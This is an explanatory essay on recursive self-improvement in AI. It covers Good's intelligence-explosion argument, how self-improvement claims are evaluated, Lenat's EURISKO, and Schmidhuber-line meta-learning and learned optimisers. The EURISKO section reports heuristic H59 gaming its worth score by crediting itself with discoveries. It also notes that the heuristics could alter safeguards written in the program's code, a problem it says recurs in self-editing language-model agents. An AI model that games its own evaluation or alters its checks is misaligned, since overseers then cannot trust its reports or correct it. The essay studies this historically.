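# Recursive self-improvement in AI: the work done on it and why most researchers left it alone

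## What recursive self-improvement means and which work counts

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system improves its own ability to improve itself, so that one gain makes the next easier. The idea dates from the early 1960s, before any machine could attempt it. People have since applied the term to very different things, including a program that edits its own source code, a language model that learns from its own answers, and a company whose current AI does much of the work on the next one. Only some of these fully meet the definition.

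### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, a runaway growth in ability that would leave human intelligence far behind. People would need to invent only the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Writers still quote the passage, for instance in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, though shorter quotations tend to drop the condition about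 docility.

Good had described a route to such machines in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which started from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would buy a machine with the intelligence of a baby, and spending a little more would buy a baby Newton. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good's guess for the date was 1978. A selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, in which case people could let it improve itself instead, say by growing larger. Good therefore considered both building a successor and self-modification from the start. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes the 1965 argument as a feedback process in technology that does not require one program to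 rewrite its own code.

The first step of the argument follows from the definition, because a machine that beats every human at everything also beats human engineers at designing machines. The later steps need another premise. The second machine may be better than the first, yet designing the third may be much harder for it than designing the second was for the first. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, as Yampolskiy (2015) reports in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. It says that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next AI. If the thesis holds, a chain from a slightly better AI up to superintelligence follows by induction, but otherwise the improvements may dwindle before they get that far.

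Good's starting point is already superhuman, but most later discussion starts lower. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A seed AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, is a less capable initial system built to improve itself up to general intelligence. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007 tied RSI to growth in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its task performance. Nobody knows how small a seed could be, but a researcher could try to build one, which was not true of Good's machine.

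### The parts of an improving system

Any system that improves itself has an improver, which finds and installs changes, and an evaluator, which scores them. The evaluator might be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a benchmark, a learned judge or a person.

Most present-day systems run on language models. The base model is the trained neural network, and the harness is the surrounding prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn it into an agent able to pursue a goal over many steps. Harnesses matter for recursive self-improvement because they consist of text and ordinary code, so an agent can edit its own harness like any other file, whereas changing the base model's weights requires a training run.

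In a coding agent, the base model writes the code and the harness opens files and runs tests. If the agent is told to improve its own harness, it becomes an improver. The benchmark used to decide whether to keep the edited harness is the evaluator.

### Three things that share the name

In its weakest sense, "self-improvement" means that a system gets better at a task. A language model that drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it may well produce a better answer, but it starts the next task with the same abilities as before.

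A system that changes its own improver is a different case. If the coding agent rewrites the instructions it uses to look for improvements, it will search differently next time, and the new search may be better or worse.

Recursive self-improvement can also refer to a research process in which AI helps build the next AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and states that the company is not there yet. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses it more loosely for any loop in which AI speeds up AI research and that research yields faster, better or more numerous AI systems. The improver in this case is the entire laboratory, including its staff and computers. Yampolskiy calls such arrangements indirect RSI, and uses "direct" only for a system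 that makes all the modifications itself. Yampolskiy also questioned whether any "self" is improving if the scientists stay the same while their tools get better.

An increase in the share of a laboratory's work done by AI does not show that recursive self-improvement is under way, because AI could write nearly all of the code while progress continued at its old rate.

### Getting better at getting better

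Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels. Self-modification alters the code without improving it, as when a computer virus scrambles its own code to escape detection. Self-improvement makes the software perform better, usually by tuning it against a well-understood measure, and the gains tend to shrink once the easy ones are gone. Recursive self-improvement requires that the system "gets better at getting better". Yampolskiy puts meta-learning, in which a system adjusts its own learning procedure from experience, on the second level. That could be disputed, since a learning procedure is a kind of improver.

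Adding hardware does not bring a system to the top level. A program that buys extra memory runs faster but is no better at improving itself; to get better at that, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Running a program on itself is not enough either. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own source code. This can make the compiler faster without giving it new ways to optimise code. As an illustration, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain.

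Suppose a program sorts a list in 100 seconds, and a ten-hour search finds a change that cuts the time by 10%, to 90 seconds. This is one round of self-improvement. Someone could restart the search and, with luck, find another 10% reduction, but each round would take another ten hours.

Suppose a second program finds the same speed-ups in the same order but also applies each one to its own search. Its searches then take ten hours, nine hours, 8.1 hours and so on, each 10% shorter than the one before.

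| Rounds completed | Sorting time (seconds) | Total hours, fixed search | Total hours, improving search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 50 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 100 | 65.1 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 200 | 87.8 |

After *n* rounds, the improving search has used 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) hours. That total stays below 100 for any *n*, so in theory the program could complete infinitely many rounds in just over four days. Genewein and colleagues call the general pattern hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. They add that friction in real, finite systems normally flattens such curves well before they reach infinity.

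The example also shows how much the result depends on assuming that every round yields another 10%. With the compiler's figures instead, the search time drops from ten hours to eight, then to 7.76, and stays about there, so the improver gets better without an explosion.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) that require an intelligence explosion should be treated with care. Yampolskiy theorises that a true RSI system would escape diminishing returns, and knew of no working example in 2015. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*. They count any system that modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated version for later tasks and self-modifications, even if those modifications get no easier. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review about robots and other embodied systems, also requires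 that the improver itself be revised. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) goes further and requires a successor to achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater one with the same resources.

That last condition is roughly the right test for which work counts. In recursive self-improvement proper, the improved system carries out the next round of improvement, and does it better than the previous version did. How long this can continue is a separate question.

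### Three questions for any candidate

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a useful test, which is whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. A system can repeatedly update its memory or skills under one fixed rule without meeting this test. Some cases are hard to classify. When a model generates solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains on them, the procedure stays the same, but the improved model generates the next batch.

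*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows why rising scores cannot establish that the improver got better. Two states of a system, A and B, could have equal benchmark scores even though any improver would gain 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If an early improver worked on A and a later one on B, the later one would appear eight times as good, but the entire difference would come from the starting point. A swap test avoids this problem by giving the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing what each produces.

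One test of recursive self-improvement is whether the system keeps a change and uses it in the next round. A better answer that is lost when the task ends fails this test, and a stronger agent can fail it too. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that an improvement mechanism is handed down only if later generations run the revised procedure. Saving a higher-scoring agent in an archive is not enough if the same outer program still makes the improvements.

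**Who or what judges it?** An unreliable judge can make a loop look productive when nothing is improving. Zihan Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when a system tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that sets a new record on a noisy test. Counting the original, the *i*-th score has a 1-in-*i* chance of being the highest so far, so the expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. If the noise follows a bell curve, the reported score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while the true gain is zero. Real test errors are rarely this independent, so the figures are only a reference point, but they show why a score from the test used to choose the changes is poor evidence on its own.

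A project can reasonably count as research on RSI if it aimed to change the system that makes the improvements, even if it failed. This includes the Gödel machine, which began as pure theory. It is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Borderline work also counts, as long as its aims are not mistaken for results.

### Where most of the work sits

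The broadest map of recent work is a July 2026 survey. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. One is what the system improves:

| What the system improves | Typical case | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | An agent revises its answers or edits its harness | 393 |
| Its weights, through training | A model trains on solutions it generated | 340 |
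| Its evaluator | A system builds better judges or tests | 318 |
| The research process | Agents propose ideas and run experiments | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

The second axis is how much checking people still do. At one end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, an automatic signal scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. At the other end, called the closed loop, the system proposes, tests and installs changes with no human review.

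Nearly all of the papers fall in the middle, and nearly all study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, which means improving a system against a fixed, outside evaluator. Very few systems close the loop and also rewrite their own standard for improvement, which is the survey's test for open-ended RSI.

That test is stricter on one point than the definition above, because it counts an agent that rewrites its own improver as bounded if a fixed benchmark scores the results. The finding therefore does not mean that hardly anyone has worked on the improver. The survey's first axis doesn't show how many have, because it has no category for the improver and puts both an agent that polishes a draft and an agent that rewrites its own source code in the first row. Liu and colleagues do list the improver as a separate target, alongside outputs, models, harnesses and environments.

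In an audit by Zihan Chen and colleagues, 26 of 90 studies that describe their own systems as RSI claim to have produced a better improver. Twenty-three of those 26 report some related comparison, but only four ran an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on equal budgets. Chen and colleagues searched for the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, so the audit misses work that goes by other names.

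The survey also has limitations. One person classified the papers, largely by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts. The survey doesn't cover work that companies leave unpublished, and its sample begins in 2024, decades after people began trying to build programs that improve their own improvers.

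## EURISKO: a program that rewrote its own rules

EURISKO was an early attempt to build a program that could improve its own ability to improve. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976, after an earlier program called AM had stopped finding useful things. AM explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. EURISKO stored its heuristics as data, so one heuristic could rewrite another. It produced new heuristics that Lenat kept, and its designs won two national wargame championships. It is much less clear whether EURISKO made itself better at improving itself.

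### AM and its fixed rules

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and about 250 heuristics. It modified and combined concepts, looked for examples, and kept whatever its heuristics rated as interesting, without a particular theorem to prove.

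*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how AM reached the natural numbers, then addition and multiplication. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. From there AM arrived at a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

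After about 200 discoveries, the share of AM's new concepts worth having fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets were poor guides to number theory. Adding some new heuristics by hand raised the success rate slightly. The obvious next step was to write a program that could find its own.

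### Heuristics as data

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains that the program stored each concept as a unit, a record with named slots. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a wargame, had slots for the kinds of weapon it belonged to, the damage it did, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1000. When simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, their worth dropped from 500 to 100.

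A heuristic was also a unit, with slots for its conditions, its actions and its past performance, so EURISKO needed no special machinery to work on its own rules. A heuristic for generalising concepts could generalise another heuristic in the same way.

Every broad topic had an agenda, a list of proposed tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. EURISKO chose a topic, took the top task, ran the relevant heuristics and reviewed what had happened, often adding new tasks. Lenat stored this control loop as units too, hoping the program would improve it, but changes to the control code "always resulted in bugs".

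Editing the heuristics went better, though a typical edit was still a mistake. Lenat describes one case, a heuristic labelled H12 that had worked many times. Another heuristic was to try generalising any operator with a good record, so EURISKO added a task to generalise H12 to its agenda. H12 had a quick preliminary test for whether it might be relevant, made up of several conditions joined by AND. A third heuristic copied H12 but replaced AND with OR, so that meeting any one condition was enough.

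The copy passed its preliminary test much more often than the original, but was actually relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another generalising the preliminary test at all, and a third changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It permanently kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of the one about preliminary tests.

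This is a small but real change to the improver, because a failed edit altered how the program made later edits.

EURISKO also made general rules more specific. One of its general heuristics was to replace a function with another that could often do the same job with less computation. Lisp, the language EURISKO ran in, has two equality tests: EQ, which quickly checks whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL, which also accepts separate objects with the same contents. EURISKO derived a specific rule from the general one, to use EQ instead of EQUAL wherever possible, and applied it to its own code. Most of the resulting changes were bugs, since the two tests are not interchangeable, but a few were improvements.

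### Fleets and chips

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so there were far too many combinations to try them all. The battles involved little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rulebooks by hand and supplied a conventional starting fleet of about 20 large ships with huge guns. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that a fleet like this was optimal. EURISKO mutated the fleet, simulated battles between the variants, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided later mutations. Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles.

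The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle it lost about 50 ships while destroying all 20 of the enemy's. It won the 1981 national championship, although Lenat had never played the game. Several opponents resigned after a round or two, and one resigned before either side fired.

Much of the advantage came from oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat readily accepted that these were loopholes with little relevance to real naval design.

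The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made most of the specific designs illegal or useless, but the more general heuristics still applied. One of them recommended nearly extreme solutions over fully extreme ones, and it quickly led to a ship with almost no defences that filled a key role in the new fleet. That fleet, mostly fast and unarmoured, also won. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if EURISKO entered and won again, so Lenat stopped entering it.

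Lenat checked EURISKO's results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, deleting heuristics that looked wrong and rewarding ones that looked good. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said neither could have won alone. The program came up with all the innovative designs, while Lenat spotted errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of time. The split is his rough estimate, but it rules out the popular picture of a machine that became champion on its own.

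The chip work had a similar division of labour. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982), Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons applied EURISKO to three-dimensional microelectronic devices, which a new laser technique had made possible. The program generated a device, worked out how its outputs depended on its inputs, and checked whether it did anything useful. It soon rediscovered well-known components, including a standard type of transistor. James Gibbons, the project's chip expert, then decided that the team was working at too low a level of detail, so they changed the representation.

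Heuristics favouring symmetry now produced a compact device that computed the logical functions NAND and OR simultaneously. Only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times the 1,300 hours of computing spent on fleets. Some finds were of doubtful use; Johnson mentions a memory cell best suited to the surface of a Möbius strip.

EURISKO found less in mathematics, which AM had already explored. In about 500 hours of running, it produced 200 concepts that Lenat judged interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and seven useful new types of slot. None of the heuristics was the kind AM had lacked, a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory.

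### The heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, rose to a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but at first could not see why it was so valuable. Whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO raised the worth of heuristics credited with good discoveries, so H59's worth rose even though it had discovered nothing.

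The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard written there, so a patch would not have been enough. Lenat eventually moved a small amount of code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify. This worked by making EURISKO less self-modifying. The same kind of problem has since reappeared in language-model agents that rewrite their own code.

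In another case, EURISKO created a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. Luckily, this heuristic was one of the first to be deleted.

### Why AM had been lucky

By the early 1980s Lenat had a new explanation of AM's success. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) acknowledge that learning new heuristics proved much harder than expected. They attribute the difficulty to representation, the form in which a program stores knowledge.

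AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a "set of sets" checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for lists of lists, another sensible concept. Lisp and mathematics are so closely related that small, blind edits to short programs often gave meaningful mathematics. AM had in effect been exploring short Lisp programs, and as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same edits stopped producing meaningful concepts.

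Heuristics had no such relationship with Lisp. In early versions of EURISKO, each heuristic consisted of an IF slot and a THEN slot, and many of these slots held more than a page of code. A random change to a page of code usually breaks it, and Lenat reports that the results were terrible "time after time".

To fix this, Lenat divided the code among dozens of narrower slots. For example, many heuristics printed a message just before finishing, so he created a slot for final messages and moved the printing instructions there. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small edits began to yield useful heuristics again. EURISKO could also propose slots itself, and on average there was one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics.

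This explanation is plausible, but Lenat admitted that it was circular, since the results it was meant to explain had suggested it. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, accepts the point about representation but adds another cause, based on a partial reimplementation of both programs. AM got from sets to numbers through a heuristic called Canonize, which converted lists of equal length into identical rows of marks. Lenat himself named these rows "Numbers". Canonize could recognise only a few predetermined ways of grouping lists and could do nothing further with the rows it produced, so AM used it only once. In Haase's view, discovery continues only if a program can use its new concepts as raw material for the next ones, a condition close to the requirement for recursion.

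EURISKO also needed a person to supply the basic concepts of every new field, as Lenat had done with the 146 for Traveller. According to LessWrong's entry on EURISKO, this limitation led Lenat to start Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts and concepts, with software for reasoning about them. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat originally meant Cyc to supply knowledge to EURISKO's discovery engine. In practice, Cyc shifted Lenat's work from self-improvement to writing down what people already know.

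### What outsiders could check

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM, Lenat's first program, as an example of a wider problem in AI research. Researchers built large programs with impressive output but left it unclear which techniques had produced it. Some of AM's published rules relied on undefined terms, such as two expressions being "structurally similar", and procedures that Lenat had not described might have done much of the program's work. In their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, they warn that a working program can make a written theory seem credible even when the two do not match in detail.

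They were criticizing AM, but the objection applies more strongly to EURISKO. Lenat said in his thesis where to find AM's files, but White_Flame notes that he kept EURISKO's code private. Independent witnesses saw EURISKO win its tournaments, but the accounts of which heuristics it invented, and how much they helped, come almost entirely from Lenat.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained in 1987 that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why AM succeeded and failed. Haase was more generous, noting that most AI projects of the time were never re-examined, while Lenat had spent years trying to diagnose AM. Both have a point, since Lenat's diagnosis was unusually frank but did not include controlled experiments.

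Such experiments are now more feasible. White_Flame found source code for both programs in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death, and seveno4 has published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on modern computers.

### EURISKO's answers to the three questions

EURISKO kept some changes and used them in later rounds. The rule against replacing AND with OR became a permanent part of the program, and heuristics from the 1981 fleet helped in designing the 1982 one. EURISKO's attempts to rewrite its control loop produced nothing worth keeping.

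It is harder to say whether the changes made EURISKO better at improving itself. Lenat never reported a swap test of the old heuristics against the new ones. The closest he came was a simulation of biological evolution in which EURISKO learned heuristics about which mutations go well together. Lenat says the simulated animals hardly progressed under random mutation but progressed quickly when heuristics guided it. That is evidence that heuristics helped with the task, though he gives no figures. It doesn't show that EURISKO got better at finding new heuristics.

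The 1982 tournament also suggests that the new heuristics helped EURISKO work faster. The final rules came out only about a week beforehand, which Lenat said would have been too little time in the first year. But by then he had already entered the game's concepts and had a year's experience using the program on it, so the new heuristics can't explain all of the speedup. The largest documented gain in EURISKO's ability to create heuristics came from the move to smaller slots, which was mainly a human redesign.

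Simulated battles gave a fairly objective test of EURISKO's fleets, and the tournaments confirmed the result. New heuristics were judged only by their worth scores, which H59 showed could be manipulated, and by Lenat's regular inspections. EURISKO was therefore not a closed loop, and Lenat's 60% share of the credit for the fleet win includes much of the work of evaluation.

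## Learning to learn, from a 1987 thesis to automated machine learning

EURISKO depended on Lenat to tell good heuristics from bad ones. In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student at the Technical University of Munich, proposed leaving that choice to simulated evolution. His diploma thesis began a line of work on meta-learning, or learning to learn, that later became part of mainstream machine learning, though it was mostly not called RSI. This research has produced learning rules that beat hand-written ones. In most of it, though, a fixed procedure written by people finds the rules, and the rules never replace that procedure.

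### Evolution applied to itself

Genetic programming takes a population of programs, randomly changes and combines them, scores the results on a task and keeps the better ones. A person normally writes the rules for changing and combining programs. As Schmidhuber recounts in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020), the thesis treated those rules as programs too, and used genetic programming to evolve them. Above this meta-level, a meta-meta-level evolved ways of evolving the rules, and so on upwards.

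Each added level multiplies the number of tests. If one run of evolution tests 1,000 programs, testing 1,000 ways of running evolution takes a million tests, and one more level brings the total to a billion. However many levels there are, the procedure at the top is still written by hand.

In the thesis, Schmidhuber also tried a design without a tower, a small programming language that could inspect and extend itself. He concedes in the abstract, which Langdon reproduces in a bibliography of genetic programming, that the results are "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference" and that the available computers were clearly too weak.

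Schmidhuber (2017) nevertheless calls the thesis the first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI. EURISKO was running years earlier, and the thesis abstract names it as a source of ideas, so the claim holds only if EURISKO is excluded. Schmidhuber (2003) gives a reason to exclude it in *Gödel Machines*, where he describes Lenat's program as human-assisted and non-autonomous. That description is fair, but the thesis itself had no working example of self-reference.

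### The success-story algorithm

By 1994 Schmidhuber had a design that combined all the levels of learning in one self-modifying policy. The policy is everything about the learner that can change, including its learning algorithm. It might be a table of probabilities for choosing the next instruction, where some instructions alter the table. Learning is then one of the learner's actions, and the learner can change when and how it learns.

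A learner like this can easily ruin itself. The safeguard is the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe in full. The learner has a single life, its clock never restarts, and time spent on learning counts like any other time. The procedure is short:

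1. Before changing its policy, the learner saves the old values on a stack, where the last item in is the first out.
2. Every so often, it compares its average reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint with the average since the checkpoint before that, or since the start of its life if there is none.
3. If the average since the latest checkpoint is higher, the changes stay, and the learner adds a new checkpoint recording the time and its total reward.
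4. Otherwise it undoes every change made since the latest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint, and repeats the comparison with those that remain.

In an invented example, the learner makes change A after its first checkpoint, B after its second and C after its third.

| Time | Total reward | Rate since latest checkpoint | Rate since the one before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | none yet | none yet | First checkpoint, then change A |
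| 200 | 30 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 30/200 = 0.15 | A stays; second checkpoint, then change B |
| 300 | 60 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 50/200 = 0.25 | B stays; third checkpoint, then change C |
| 400 | 80 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 50/200 = 0.25 | C goes, along with the third checkpoint |

The learner now has to recheck B. Its average reward since the second checkpoint is 50/200 = 0.25, against 70/300 = 0.23 since the first, so B stays and the learner sets a new checkpoint at time 400. In general, if *R*(*t*) is the total reward at time *t* and the surviving checkpoints are at times *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, each check leaves the learner with

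*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*ₖ))/(*t* − *t*ₖ).

In the example, this is 0.20 < 0.23 < 0.25.

The rule scores a change by everything that happens after it, including the effects of later changes. This is deliberate, because an early change may be valuable mainly for improving later learning. But a change can also be undone because later changes did harm. If the total at time 400 had been 65, the recheck would have compared 35/200 = 0.175 with 55/300 = 0.183, and B would have been undone too, even though rewards rose after B and fell only after C. A useless change can also survive because the tasks got easier. The learner has only one life, with no second copy to compare it against, so this check is much weaker than a swap test.

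In one experiment, an agent had to find a growing set of goals in a maze, using a learning method that made successful instructions more likely. Adding the success-story algorithm, which undoes bad changes, cut the total number of steps it needed from 1.82 million to 873,000. Only about 6% of the changes survived. This shows that undoing bad changes helps, but the agent could not alter the learning method itself.

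Another learner could change itself. It had seven instructions, including arithmetic ones and one that raised the probability of a chosen instruction by 15%. It had to compute increasingly difficult formulas, from *x* + *y* to (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸. After about 100 million attempts it could compute the last one almost perfectly. Random search would have needed around 10¹⁷ attempts. About 200 of the roughly 500,000 changes the learner had made to itself were still in force.

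Soon after the start, this learner sharply increased how often it used its self-modifying instruction, and near the end, with little left to learn, it cut back. So it changed the way it learned, but Schmidhuber and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell how much it used self-modification to get better at self-modification. Random search is also a weak comparison, since the learner had practised on easier formulas first. A learner with a fixed learning rule and the same practice would have been a better comparison.

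### Networks that change their own weights

A neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally change only during training, under a hand-written algorithm. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), Schmidhuber described a network with extra inputs and outputs for reading and rewriting its own weights. He argued that the network could in principle run and improve its own learning algorithm.

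Almost three decades later, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, found "few if any practical studies" of such networks and built a faster version. The 1993 network addressed its weights individually, while the new one alters a whole matrix at once. At each step the matrix *W* takes an input and produces an output, a key *k*, a query *q* and a learning rate β. It then looks up what it currently returns for the key and for the query, and shifts itself so that the key returns something closer to the query's value:

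*W*_new = *W* + σ(β) (*W*φ(*q*) − *W*φ(*k*)) ⊗ φ(*k*)

φ turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to one, σ maps β into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another, which gives a matrix of changes. Because *W* produces *k*, *q* and β, each change to *W* affects how *W* makes the next one.

The benefits were modest. Irie and colleagues compared the network with DeltaNet, a similar design in which fixed weights control changing ones. The two were about equal at learning to recognise images from a few examples. When the task switched midway from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-modifying network scored 53.3% on the photographs and DeltaNet 50.4%. On unseen levels of six video games, it scored 20.0 and DeltaNet 18.6, a difference that could be noise. However, the network's score fell to 15.3 without self-modification.

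The network also loses its changes after each episode, because every episode starts from the same initial weights. Gradient descent, the standard hand-written training method, sets those weights. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same mechanism, describes them as encoding a seed algorithm for self-modification. Only gradient descent improves the seed, and Irie and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They planned separate tasks to measure self-improvement, and they warn that nothing guarantees that a network's self-modifications will preserve the objective it was trained for.

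Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without gradient descent. They first pointed out that letting a network rewrite its own weights adds nothing to what it can represent, as long as a hand-written method sets the starting values. An ordinary network with enough memory can store another network's weights in its memory and simulate every change to them.

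Kirsch and Schmidhuber's alternative keeps a pool of networks and runs the better ones more often. Each run produces a modified network, which joins the pool. In one test, the system started from random weights and had to choose between two levers, only one of which gave a reward. It learned to pick the right one after about 40 modifications, no faster than hill climbing, which makes random changes and keeps the best result. But at balancing a pole on a cart, it improved faster than hill climbing, and they infer that the pool was selecting for networks that were good at modifying themselves. This is better evidence than the formula experiment provides, because the two methods differed only in where the changes came from. The result is still tiny, since the best network kept the pole up for only about 100 steps.

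### Optimisers that train optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. Adam and its variant AdamW are the usual hand-designed choices. A learned optimiser is a small neural network used in their place. An inner loop uses the learned optimiser to train a model, and an outer loop adjusts the optimiser so that this training goes better. The outer loop normally uses Adam or a similar optimiser.

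Training an optimiser is an optimisation problem, so a learned optimiser can train other optimisers. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reports using a finished learned optimiser to train new ones from scratch, and compares this to a compiler that compiles its own source code.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, did not use Adam to train the optimisers. They started with ten random optimisers and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 training tasks, then copied the better one along with the optimiser that had been training it. At first the optimisers learned slowly or failed completely. After some days they matched Adam run with a single fixed setting, and because they were also doing the outer training, progress sped up. After ten days on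 a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, they beat a version of Adam tuned separately for each task.

This is the strongest case for RSI in this line of work, because the improved optimiser carries out the next round of improvement and the rounds get faster. But the tasks in the comparison came from the same set used for training, and the paper doesn't report a run with Adam in the outer loop, so it is unclear whether self-training gained anything over the usual method. Optimisers that start out random also have a lot of easy progress to make.

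### Searching for architectures and algorithms

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, has by contrast mostly improved one part of a learning system and left the search method unchanged. Architecture search, the best-known example, looks for a good arrangement of a network's layers, but people design the layers and the training method. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *AutoML-Zero* that these search spaces contain so many good designs that sophisticated search methods are often only slightly better than picking at random.

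AutoML-Zero removed most of that help. It starts with empty programs and evolves complete learning algorithms from 65 mathematical operations at roughly high-school level. Each program has three parts, which set up its memory, make predictions and learn from examples. In every cycle, the system deletes the oldest program, copies the best of a small random sample and makes a random change to the copy. Good programs can be as rare as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task, so the system tests thousands of them per second on each processor core.

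Evolution rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. It then found programs that beat such networks on simple image tasks, using techniques that researchers had also invented, such as averaging weights over time. The evolved programs can learn, but none of them takes part in the evolutionary search. Citing Lenat's work and Schmidhuber's thesis, Real and colleagues acknowledge that they share similar goals but have "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement".

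### Does any of this count?

| Work | What changes | What people fixed | Does the improved part make the next change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 thesis | Programs and the rules for breeding them | The top level | Yes, below the top |
| Success-story learner | Its instructions' probabilities, including those for learning | The instructions, the reward and the undo rule | Yes |
| Irie and colleagues | Initial weights | Gradient descent and the update formula | Only within an episode |
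| Kirsch and Schmidhuber | All weights | The update formula and the selection rule | Yes |
| Metz and colleagues | The optimiser's weights | Its architecture, the tasks and the contest | Yes |
| Architecture search | The arrangement of layers | The layers, the training method and the search | No |
| AutoML-Zero | The learning algorithm | The operations, the random changes and the scoring | No |

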